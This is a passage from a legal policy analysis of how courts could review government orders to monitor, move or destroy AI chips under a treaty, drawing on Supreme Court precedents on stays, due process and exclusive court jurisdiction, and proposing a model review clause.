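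Jean Marc Nken wanted to avoid removal to Cameroon while the Fourth Circuit considered his case. Under a 1996 statute, no court could "enjoin" a removal unless the person showed by clear and convincing evidence that the law prohibited it. Seven Supreme Court justices held that this stricter test did not apply to Nken, because he had asked for a stay, which suspends the order giving officials authority to act, rather than an injunction, which directs what officials do. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought a stay was a kind of injunction. A chip statute that barred only injunctions would raise the same dispute, so a complete ban would have to mention stays, injunctions and orders postponing an action's effective date.

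The Court's reasoning about irreparable harm is just as relevant to chips. Before 1996, a person's case ended when he left the country, so Congress paused most deportations automatically until the court had ruled. The 1996 law let people continue their cases from abroad and ended the automatic pause. Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that deportation was a serious burden but not irreparable in itself, since someone who won could return and regain the same status. By that logic, shredding a lab's servers is irreparable, but moving them is not as long as the lab can get them back.

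According to the Wikipedia article *Nken v. Holder*, the government admitted to the Supreme Court in 2012 that its briefs had overstated how reliably it brought back people it had wrongly deported. Chip owners could cite that admission against any general promise to return their hardware. A statute would be more convincing if it set a date for returning the chips and made the government pay the cost of returning them.

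### How Congress has limited temporary relief

Another clause of the 1996 immigration law bars every court except the Supreme Court from acting to "enjoin or restrain the operation of" the main rules on detention and removal. It makes an exception for relief to "an individual alien". In *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022), detained immigrants in California and Washington State had won class-wide injunctions requiring bond hearings after about six months. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the district judges had no power to issue them. They rejected the argument that Congress had protected only the lawful operation of the rules, so the bar applies even if the government is misreading the statute.

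If Congress copied this clause, a university could still ask a judge to protect its own servers, but a class action could no longer produce an injunction for every owner. That would close one of the two routes to wider relief that survived *Trump v. CASA*. It is less clear whether the clause would also bar a class-wide declaration that the government is breaking the law, because the Court did not decide that question. The due process objection is weak, since each owner could still ask a judge for protection. The drawback for the government is that thousands of owners might do so separately.

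Congress went further in a 1996 law on prison lawsuits, which lets a state ask a judge to end a long-running injunction over prison conditions. If the judge has not ruled within 30 days, or up to 90 with good cause, the request suspends the injunction until the judge rules. Indiana made such a request in 1997 about its Pendleton prison. The prisoners asked the judge to keep the injunction in force, and he agreed.

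The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Miller v. French* (2000). Writing for the Court, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that courts should require the "clearest command" before concluding that Congress had taken away their power to give temporary relief. But she found that Congress had given such a command by providing that the request "shall operate as a stay" for a defined period. Seven justices agreed with this reading. Five of them also held that the law respected the separation of powers, because Congress had changed the standard that prison injunctions must meet and the suspension gave effect to that change.

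The decision is the government's best modern authority for a ban, but O'Connor left open whether a time limit could be so short that it denied people due process, "particularly in a complex case". Justice David Souter thought that if a judge did not have enough time to establish the facts, Congress might in practice have taken over the judge's job. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, doubted that 90 days would always be enough to review complex orders, such as a court's orders in Puerto Rico that had come to cover 21 prison institutions.

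*Miller v. French* also concerned something a judge could restore. Prisoners might suffer while the injunction was suspended, but if they won, it would come back into force and improve their conditions. If the government had already shredded a lab's servers, a ruling for the lab would not bring them back.

### The due process argument, premise by premise

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. An owner attacking a total ban on temporary relief would argue as follows:

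1. The owner has a property right in the chips.
2. Destroying them cannot be undone.
3. A hearing afterwards cannot restore them, so it comes too late.
4. A statute that allows destruction while forbidding every court to pause it therefore denies due process.

The first premise is easy to establish for chips that the owner bought lawfully. The government's best reply is that nobody has a right to keep something dangerous. In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage company, claiming the meat had gone bad. A city ordinance required them to destroy such food at once, without a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ordinance in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). Justice Rufus Peckham reasoned that unfit food kept for sale is "a nuisance of the most dangerous kind", but he added that the inspectors' opinion did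 not settle whether the food was unfit. Congress could similarly classify undeclared chip clusters as dangerous, but a lab could still dispute whether its 20 chips were such a cluster.

In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to destroy property that posed no danger to people. Red cedars can carry a fungus that does them little harm but ruins nearby apple crops. The state ordered a landowner to cut down his ornamental cedars and paid him only for the work of removing them, though he could keep the wood. The justices unanimously held that a state may sacrifice one kind of property to save another that it considers more valuable to the public. Government lawyers would certainly cite this case to defend destroying chips, but it doesn't support a ban on pausing the destruction. The Virginia statute let owners appeal to a local court first, and the justices noted that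 an owner suffered no disadvantage until a court had ruled that the statute applied.

The government could dispute the second premise by pointing out that chips are mass-produced, so an owner with enough money can buy identical ones. That argument fails if the treaty also restricts the sale of new chips. Destruction can also eliminate evidence. The cold storage company's lawyers argued that once the inspectors had destroyed the poultry, its owner could never prove that it had been sound. A lab would have invoices and serial numbers to show how many chips it owned, but whether two racks formed one cluster might depend on their cabling. The agency could reduce this problem by recording the layout before it touched anything.

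Precedent is least favourable to the third premise. Peckham held that a hearing after the destruction was enough, because the owner could sue the inspectors, who would lose unless they convinced a jury that the food had been unfit. The company objected that the poultry would keep for three months, which left plenty of time for a hearing. Peckham answered that this was largely for the legislature to decide. He added that guarding the food in the meantime would cost money and might not work.

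Later decisions treat *North American Cold Storage* as an exception. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the justices struck down state laws that let creditors have goods seized without a prior hearing. Two years later, in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.*, the U.S. Supreme Court let Puerto Rico seize a yacht without warning after police had found marijuana on board. Justice William Brennan applied three conditions for seizing first and holding the hearing later:

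- The seizure serves an important public interest.
- There is a special need for very prompt action.
- A government official, not a private party, decides that the seizure is justified under a narrowly drawn statute.

The yacht met the second condition because someone warned in advance could have sailed it away, hidden it or destroyed it. A house is different because nobody can hide it. Federal officials seized James Good's home in Hawaii without telling him first, four and a half years after police found drugs there. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), five justices held that he should have had notice and a hearing unless there was an emergency. The government could have protected its interests with less intrusive measures than seizure.

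Chips are more like yachts. An owner with a van could hide a small cluster overnight, which is a good reason to collect it first and hold the hearing later. That reason no longer applies once the chips are in a guarded facility. Puerto Rico's law was consistent with this. Officials had to send a notice within ten days of seizing the yacht, and the government took it for official use only after another 15 days had passed without a challenge. The yacht remained intact during that time.

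*North American Cold Storage* is therefore the only one of these cases that approved destruction before any hearing, and the Chicago ordinance in that case did not forbid a judge to stop the inspectors in an extreme case. This makes the conclusion of the owner's argument easier to defend than its third premise. A court could accept that Congress need not give every owner a hearing before destruction, and still reject a law that bars every judge from stepping in when an agency is about to shred the wrong company's servers.

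### Monitoring, removal and destruction compared

| Chip order | What the owner loses during the case | What a later victory could restore | Would a ban on temporary relief survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring in place | Some privacy and working time | Nearly everything except exposed secrets | Probably |
| Removal, with remote access kept | Possession and some working time | The chips, if they are intact | Probably, if the court rules quickly |
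| Destruction | The chips | Their value in money | Probably not |

Under a monitoring order, a cloud company would keep its chips and customers while inspectors watched what the chips were doing. The government could present this as the kind of less intrusive measure that the majority in *Good* preferred to seizure. The company's best argument would be that inspectors might learn trade secrets, which a court cannot make them forget. Congress could address that concern by limiting what inspectors may record, or by letting the court protect confidential data while the rest of the order stays in force.

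Under a removal order, a university would lose possession of its servers and perhaps a few weeks of computing. *Fuentes* would normally entitle it to a hearing first, but the risk that owners would hide chips could justify holding the hearing later. The government could also cite *FCC v. Radiofone* (1995), in which Justice John Paul Stevens, acting alone for the U.S. Supreme Court, lifted a stay that had halted a national auction of radio licences. The challenger was contesting rules that kept it from bidding for 3 of the 493 licences. Stevens thought the lower court could still help the challenger after the auction, and that a nationwide delay would harm the public more than going ahead would harm the challenger.

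Some owners would suffer irreparable harm from a removal order even if their chips survived. A start-up might go bankrupt during the move, or find that the connection to the new facility was too slow for its work. The government would gain little by denying these owners relief, since a stay for one lab with 24 chips would hardly endanger the programme. A clause like the one at issue in *Aleman Gonzalez*, which allows relief for individuals but not for classes, might give the government most of what it needs with less constitutional risk.

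The government would have to rely heavily on *North American Cold Storage* to defend a ban that covered destruction. It could argue that chips capable of producing superintelligence threaten far more lives than 47 barrels of poultry. But spoiled food harms whoever eats it, while a chip that is switched off in a guarded building harms nobody unless someone takes it out or turns it on. Peckham doubted that guarding the poultry would work. The government could hardly make the same argument about chips, because the treaty depends on keeping them in monitored facilities. Its case would be stronger with evidence that someone was about to attack the building.

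The case for banning temporary relief depends on the facts as well as the type of order. It is strongest when a cloud company admits to owning 100,000 chips, objects only to Congress's policy and faces nothing worse than monitoring, because an early hearing would be unlikely to uncover a mistake. It is weakest when the agency wants to destroy the servers of a lab that claims to have only 15 H100-equivalents, because the agency could easily be wrong and could not reverse the error.

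### Moving the chips first and destroying them later

Congress could let removal go ahead at once and delay only the destruction:

> Before final judgment, no court may suspend an order to move chips. If an owner files a timely petition against an order to destroy chips, the agency may not destroy them until the D.C. Circuit has ruled or 270 days have passed since the petition, whichever comes first.

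Taking the chips from an owner who might hide or misuse them would meet most of the government's urgent need. Waiting to destroy them would then require storage space and guards, and leave some risk of theft. The agency could reduce the risk by disconnecting the chips, though the owner would then lose remote access until the court ruled.

Deportation rules before 1996 provided automatic pauses of this kind. A law review article, *Justice on the Fly*, recommends that courts provide temporary automatic stays in deportation cases again. For chips, an automatic pause would also spare the D.C. Circuit many emergency requests, each requiring the judges to predict who was likely to win.

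The D.C. Circuit took 213 days to rule in the TikTok case and 200 in Anthropic's, so a 180-day pause would have expired before either decision. The court might not finish even in 270 days. The text above bans stays only of removal orders, so an owner could still ask for an ordinary stay of destruction when the pause ended. If Congress banned that too, the agency could destroy the chips before the court ruled, and the owner would raise the due process question that O'Connor left open. It would be safer to let the court extend the pause once for good cause. The prison law allows an extension of up to 60 days, but not because of a crowded docket.

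### The risk of missing a treaty deadline

Any delay could put the United States in breach of the treaty. Under the draft, a state would have to give up hardware only after a confirmed violation, and the treaty's governing council would presumably set a date. Other countries would not have to accept a pending lawsuit as an excuse, because under international law a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. They might suspect the United States of using its courts to keep the chips. Disabling the chips in the meantime would not solve the problem, because under the current text even a broken chip counts as working until the international body certifies its destruction.

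A treaty deadline for destroying chips is a good reason to make the court work quickly, but it only weakly justifies forbidding the court to pause destruction. A treaty cannot override an owner's right to due process, and American negotiators would know this before they agreed to a deadline. They could ask for a clause that treats chips as surrendered once inspectors have sealed them in an approved facility, and requires that they be destroyed within a year. Other governments might want the same allowance for their own courts.

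Late destruction does not necessarily end a treaty. The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons in July 2023, more than 11 years after its final deadline under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the convention stayed in force. But the other parties could see the stockpile shrinking throughout that time. A rival that thought sealed chips could be running again within days would probably be less patient, so its inspectors would need to be able to check the seals at any time.

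## How much time a single court would save on a chip order

If one court had exclusive review, a final ruling on a chip order would probably come about four months sooner, at roughly nine months after filing instead of 13. That estimate depends on several guesses, and the faster ruling would still come long after the 120 days that the draft treaty allows for consolidating chips. If owners had only 10 or 30 days to comply, it would matter much more whether the order stayed in force during the case.

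### The seven episodes side by side

The two pipelines have separate rows here. Days run from the filing of the suit unless a cell gives another starting point.

| Episode | Court named | Filing deadline | Claims allowed | Temporary relief | Enforcement defences | Days to a ruling | Days lost to forum disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price controls | Emergency Court of Appeals | 60 days to protest, then 30 to sue | Any, on the agency's record | Barred | Barred | Over 750 from the beef regulation | 0 |
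| Trans-Alaska pipeline | Any federal district court | 60 days | Constitution, excess of authority | Barred against permits | Not barred | No suit | 0 |
| Mountain Valley | D.C. Circuit | None | Invalidity of the section, excess of authority | No separate ban | Not barred | 69 from the Act | 17 |
| Conrail | Special Court | None for most suits | Mainly price | Barred against the transfer | Not barred | 348 from the Act | 0 |
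| Clean Air Act | D.C. Circuit or regional circuit | 60 days | Any | Allowed | Barred | None in 20 months (state plans) | 839 and about 1,140 |
| Nuclear waste (Tennessee) | D.C. Circuit or home circuit | 180 days | Any | Allowed | Not barred | 462 | 291 |
| TikTok | D.C. Circuit | 165 or 90 days | Any | Allowed | Not barred | 255 | 0 |
| Anthropic | D.C. Circuit | 60 days | Any | Unsettled | Not barred | 200, rehearing requested | 0 |

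The last column mixes two measures. For Mountain Valley and Tennessee, it counts the days a court without jurisdiction held up the project. For the Clean Air Act, it counts the days until the Supreme Court settled where the cases belonged, though some of those days would have passed anyway. Conrail gets a zero because the 174-day Philadelphia injunction ended before the plan it blocked was ready.

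Two of the three statutes that led to time-consuming disputes over which court should hear a case either split cases between courts or assigned no court for challenges to part of the statute. When the third, the Mountain Valley statute, was passed, another court already had the cases. The TikTok Act sent every challenge to one court from the start and led to no such dispute, but one example is weak evidence.

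Only the Mountain Valley litigation ended within 120 days, and Congress had already approved that project.

### How long ordinary cases take

The D.C. Circuit, the court that Congress most often names, is one of the slowest at deciding appeals from federal agencies. In the year to September 2025, it took a median of 17.1 months, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C*, and only the Second Circuit was slower. The median for all the circuits in the table was 13.7 months, and the Fifth Circuit's was 8.5. In the D.C. Circuit, the briefs typically took seven months, the wait for oral argument another four, and the decision almost six more.

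The usual alternative is a district court followed by an appeal. U.S. Courts' *Table B-4* puts the median time for both stages together at 36.1 months in the D.C. Circuit and 33.9 months nationally. Going straight to the D.C. Circuit would save less than the apparent 19 months, because the two-stage figure includes criminal cases and many civil suits that have little in common with a challenge to an agency.

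The median civil case in district court took 7.1 months in Washington and 6.9 months nationally in the year to June 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. But those medians include many cases that ended without a decision by a judge. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* shows that about a quarter of the cases that closed in Washington in the year to September 2025 needed no court action. For civil cases that went to trial, the median time to reach trial was 66.4 months in Washington and 33.7 months nationally. Most challenges to agencies never need a trial, but a dispute over how many chips a lab owns might.

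The D.C. Circuit can move much faster than usual when it chooses to. It decided the TikTok and Anthropic cases in about 40 percent of its median time, which saved roughly ten months in each. Persuading the court to hurry may therefore save more time than naming it in the statute as the single court.

### The tariff cases in two courts

In the 2025–26 litigation over President Trump's tariffs, people sued both in the Court of International Trade, a specialised trial court, and in another court. Trump had imposed the tariffs under IEEPA, the emergency powers law he also used against TikTok in 2020. Federal law gives the Court of International Trade exclusive jurisdiction over suits against the government that arise out of a law "providing for" tariffs.

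Five small businesses and 12 states sued in that court, in a case called *V.O.S. Selections*. Two educational toy companies, Learning Resources and hand2mind, sued in the federal district court in Washington instead. These are the main dates in the toy companies' case, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*:

| Date | Event | Days after filing |
|---|---|---|
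| 22 April 2025 | The toy companies sue | 0 |
| 24 April 2025 | The government asks to move the case to the trade court | 2 |
| 29 May 2025 | The judge refuses and grants a preliminary injunction | 37 |
| 3 June 2025 | The judge suspends his injunction during the appeal | 42 |
| 9 September 2025 | The Supreme Court takes both cases | 140 |
| 5 November 2025 | The Supreme Court hears argument | 197 |
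| 20 February 2026 | The Supreme Court rules | 304 |

Judge Rudolph Contreras kept the toy companies' case because he thought that IEEPA did not provide for tariffs, and he thought the tariffs were probably unlawful for the same reason. Deciding which court should hear the case had become almost the same as deciding who should win. Notice & Comment's *The Supreme Court Empowered a Specialty Court* points out the odd result that an importer who sued in the trade court would practically have been conceding that the tariffs were legal.

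In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Court also held in a footnote that the trade court had exclusive jurisdiction, because the tariffs had changed the official tariff schedule and Congress treats such changes as statutory provisions. The toy companies that brought the case had therefore sued in the wrong court, and their case had to be dismissed. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog argues that this reasoning fits the text of the trade statute poorly.

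The dispute over which court should hear the tariff cases caused little delay only because *V.O.S. Selections* was already before the Supreme Court. If every importer had chosen an ordinary district court, the justices would have had to dismiss their cases after 304 days without ruling on the tariffs. A chip clause limited to orders "authorised by this Act" would allow the same argument, since an owner could claim that an unlawful order was never authorised and that the challenge therefore belonged in another court.

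The trade court route was also quick, although it had two stages. The Federal Circuit ruled in August 2025, less than five months after the suit began, while the D.C. Circuit took about seven months in each of its two expedited cases. A case that judges treat as urgent can apparently get through two courts faster than a case moving through one court at a more normal pace.

The tariffs stayed in force throughout the appeals because the lower courts suspended their own rulings. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, nearly 2,000 importers had filed refund cases in the trade court. In March 2026 one of its judges ordered refunds nationwide, reasoning that the limits in *Trump v. CASA* do not apply to a court with nationwide jurisdiction. The court paused the order two days later, after customs officials asked for more time. If the judge's reasoning survives, a single court named in a chip statute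 might also be able to stop the whole programme.

### Filing deadlines and the choice of court

A shorter filing deadline would probably do little to speed up the main case. TikTok and Anthropic both sued within two weeks, because a company about to lose something valuable does not wait until day 60 to sue. Deadlines are more useful for stopping late suits, such as one from a lab that loses interest in the main case and then objects a year later. Congress dropped the 60-day limit for challenging price controls in 1944 without obvious harm to the programme.

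The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, has advised Congress since the 1970s on which courts should hear challenges to agency actions. In 1975 it recommended that challenges to a rule go straight to a court of appeals if the agency took public comments before making the rule and a district court's decision "will ordinarily be appealed." The Conference's *Choice of Forum for Judicial Review of Agency Rules* (2024) describes this as its most significant advice on the subject. Its *Judicial Review of Preliminary Challenges to Agency Action* (1988) restates that decisions based on a formal record of evidence should normally go to the courts of appeals too.

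In its 1975 recommendation, the Administrative Conference of the United States also warned that the courts of appeals were "a scarce resource" to be reserved for major questions of law and policy. It advised leaving lesser cases to district courts.

Under this advice, a challenge to a general rule, such as a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, would go to the D.C. Circuit, because someone would certainly appeal a district judge's ruling on it. District courts would hear disputes over whether one lab has 15 chips or 20. But dividing cases between courts caused the trouble under the Clean Air Act.

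### A simple estimate

The expected time to a final ruling can be written as:

> expected time = time to decide the merits + (chance of a forum dispute × length of the dispute)

Here a final ruling means a decision by a court of appeals. Any Supreme Court review would add time to both routes. All the inputs below are assumptions.

| Scenario | Merits (days) | Chance of a forum dispute | Length of dispute (days) | Expected time (days) |
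|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, with exclusive review | 90 | 5% | 35 | 92 |
| Low, without | 140 | 5% | 35 | 142 |
| Middle, with exclusive review | 210 | 20% | 290 | 268 |
| Middle, without | 370 | 10% | 290 | 399 |
| High, with exclusive review | 520 | 40% | 840 | 856 |
| High, without | 1,100 | 20% | 840 | 1,268 |

The merits figures for exclusive review come from the 90 days that Congress gave the D.C. Circuit in the 1976 Alaska gas statute, the court's pace in the TikTok and Anthropic cases, and its median for agency appeals. For the ordinary route, the low figure comes from *V.O.S. Selections*, the middle figure adds a 200-day appeal to the 171 days that Anthropic's California case took, and the high figure is the two-stage median in Washington. The lengths of the disputes are based on the toy companies' transfer motion, the Tennessee injunction and the Oklahoma air pollution case.

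The percentages are guesses, because seven episodes are too few to estimate a rate. They are higher for exclusive review in the middle and high scenarios because the parties could argue over whether a clause naming one court covers their case. Without such a clause, many district courts could hear the case, though the government might still argue that some claims belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

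Exclusive review saves 50 days in the low scenario, 131 in the middle one and 412 in the high one. The saving depends heavily on how clearly the clause is written. Suppose the D.C. Circuit decided the merits in 210 days, but the clause was as unclear as the one in the Clean Air Act, with a 40 percent chance of an 840-day dispute. The expected time would be 546 days, almost five months longer than the middle estimate with no clause.

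The average also doesn't show how long individual owners would wait. In the middle scenario with exclusive review, four in five cases would end after 210 days and the rest after 500. The formula may also overstate the delay from disputes over which court should hear a case, because it assumes that work on the merits stops during them. In the tariff litigation, work on the merits continued while the parties argued about the court.

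### Compliance periods of 10, 30 and 180 days

All six estimates are at least 30 days, so an owner with 10 or 30 days to comply would have to act before a final ruling on either route. With 180 days, the ruling would come in time only in the low scenario, whichever route the case took. Exclusive review therefore would not affect whether the ruling comes before the deadline for any of these three periods. It would with the treaty's 120 days, but only in the low scenario.

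The middle estimates leave these gaps between the deadline and the ruling, if the owner sues on the day the order arrives:

| Time to comply | Gap with exclusive review | Gap without |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 258 days | 389 days |
| 30 days | 238 days | 369 days |
| 180 days | 88 days | 219 days |

If a 10-day order stays in force during review, a university that should have won spends 258 days without its servers. If a court suspends the order, the government and the other countries in the treaty wait those 258 days instead. Exclusive review would save four months, which would help the owner in the first case and the government in the second.

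For the government, the greater benefit of a single court is probably that challengers would have fewer chances to win a suspension. Suppose owners sue in ten district courts, and each judge has a 10 percent chance of suspending the general rule for everyone. If the judges decided independently, the chance that at least one would suspend it would be 65 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single court. Real judges read each other's opinions, so the true difference would be smaller. But TikTok benefited from having challenges in more than one court in 2020, when a judge in Washington blocked the ban a day after one in Philadelphia had refused to.

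That benefit disappears if the single court itself grants the suspension. A statute with a 10-day or 30-day period therefore has to specify when the court may suspend an order. With a period of nine months or more, as in the TikTok Act, Congress could leave the question to the judges with less risk.

### What a single court would cost

An error by the D.C. Circuit about what counts as a cluster would bind every owner, and no other circuit could disagree. Disagreement between circuits is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case, so the justices might leave the error in place for years.

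A strict deadline would mostly hurt small owners. A university department might spend the first month working out whether the order covered its servers. If it missed the deadline, it could lose both its chance to challenge the order and its defence in a penalty case.

The D.C. Circuit might also receive more cases than it could handle. It has 11 judgeships, and in the year to June 2026 it received 1,170 appeals, 310 of them from agencies, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*. It decided 476 appeals on the merits and had 1,628 pending at the end of that period. If, for illustration, 3,000 chip owners filed petitions, the petitions would equal more than two and a half years of the court's usual filings. At its present pace, the court would need more than six years to decide them, even if it did nothing else.

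A court of appeals can decide many agency cases in a year. The Ninth Circuit decided 1,256 in the year to September 2025, but it has 29 judgeships and decided about nine in ten of those cases without oral argument. Skipping oral argument would be a poor way to decide a chip order case that depends on whether a cable between two rooms makes their servers one cluster.

The Hobbs Act, which governs challenges to several agencies, offers one solution to this problem. If the agency did not have to hold a hearing and the facts are in dispute, the court of appeals transfers the case to a district court. Chip owners could likewise all file in the D.C. Circuit, which would send disputes over chip counts to district judges near the hardware. This arrangement would follow the Administrative Conference's advice without making owners guess where to sue.

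### A model clause

The clause below is in plain language, and a real statute would need tighter definitions.

| Text | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Only the D.C. Circuit may hear a challenge to anything a federal officer does, or purports to do, under this Act or any other law, to make an owner declare, move, hand over or destroy AI chips. Customs seizures and criminal investigations are exempt. | Tennessee went to a district court because the review clause covered only one part of the statute. Anthropic could use a second court because the Pentagon relied on a second law. The toy companies argued that the tariffs fell outside the law that named the trade court. |
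| This covers every argument, including that the Act or the agency is unconstitutional. An owner may petition before any agency hearing. | Axon went to a district court because review in the court of appeals would have come only after the hearing it objected to. |
| An owner has 60 days from receiving an order to petition, and may challenge the rule and any earlier decision behind it at the same time. No court has jurisdiction over a later petition. | Small firms may never see a notice in the Federal Register. Anthropic could not be sure which step it had to challenge. Courts may excuse late filings if the deadline is not jurisdictional. |
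| If the parties dispute the number of chips or whether they form one cluster, the D.C. Circuit sends that question to the district court where the chips are, which reports its findings within 30 days. | Thousands of factual disputes could swamp a court that does not hear witnesses. |
| A court that receives a case it may not hear must transfer it within three days and may not suspend the order. | The Fourth and Fifth Circuits granted stays in cases that belonged elsewhere. |
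| The D.C. Circuit must rule on the Act or a general rule within 120 days of the first petition. | The court took 200 and 213 days in cases it had agreed to expedite. |
| The D.C. Circuit may suspend an order to move chips only for an individual owner who would suffer irreparable harm. The agency may not destroy chips until the court has ruled on a timely petition or 270 days have passed. The court may extend that period once. | One early ruling could halt the whole programme. A later victory cannot restore chips that the agency has shredded. |
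| An owner who received an order and could have petitioned may not argue in a penalty case that the order is invalid. | Under *McLaughlin*, a lab could ignore the D.C. Circuit and ask a judge in another state to reject the agency's reading of the Act. |
| Owners may still seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. | That court once dismissed a utility's claim because it read the nuclear waste review clause too broadly. |

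The ban on stays by the wrong court is probably the easiest provision to attack. Courts have long had the power to keep things as they are while they decide whether they have jurisdiction, and a judge who learned that the agency was about to destroy chips unlawfully might use that power despite the ban. The separate pause on destruction makes such a stay less likely.

The 120-day limit would be hard to enforce, because Congress has no practical way to penalise judges who miss it. If the court met the limit and clear wording cut the chance of a 290-day forum dispute to 5 percent, the expected time to a ruling on a general rule would fall to about 135 days. Owners with 180 days to comply would then usually have that ruling before they had to give up their chips, but owners with 10 or 30 days would not.
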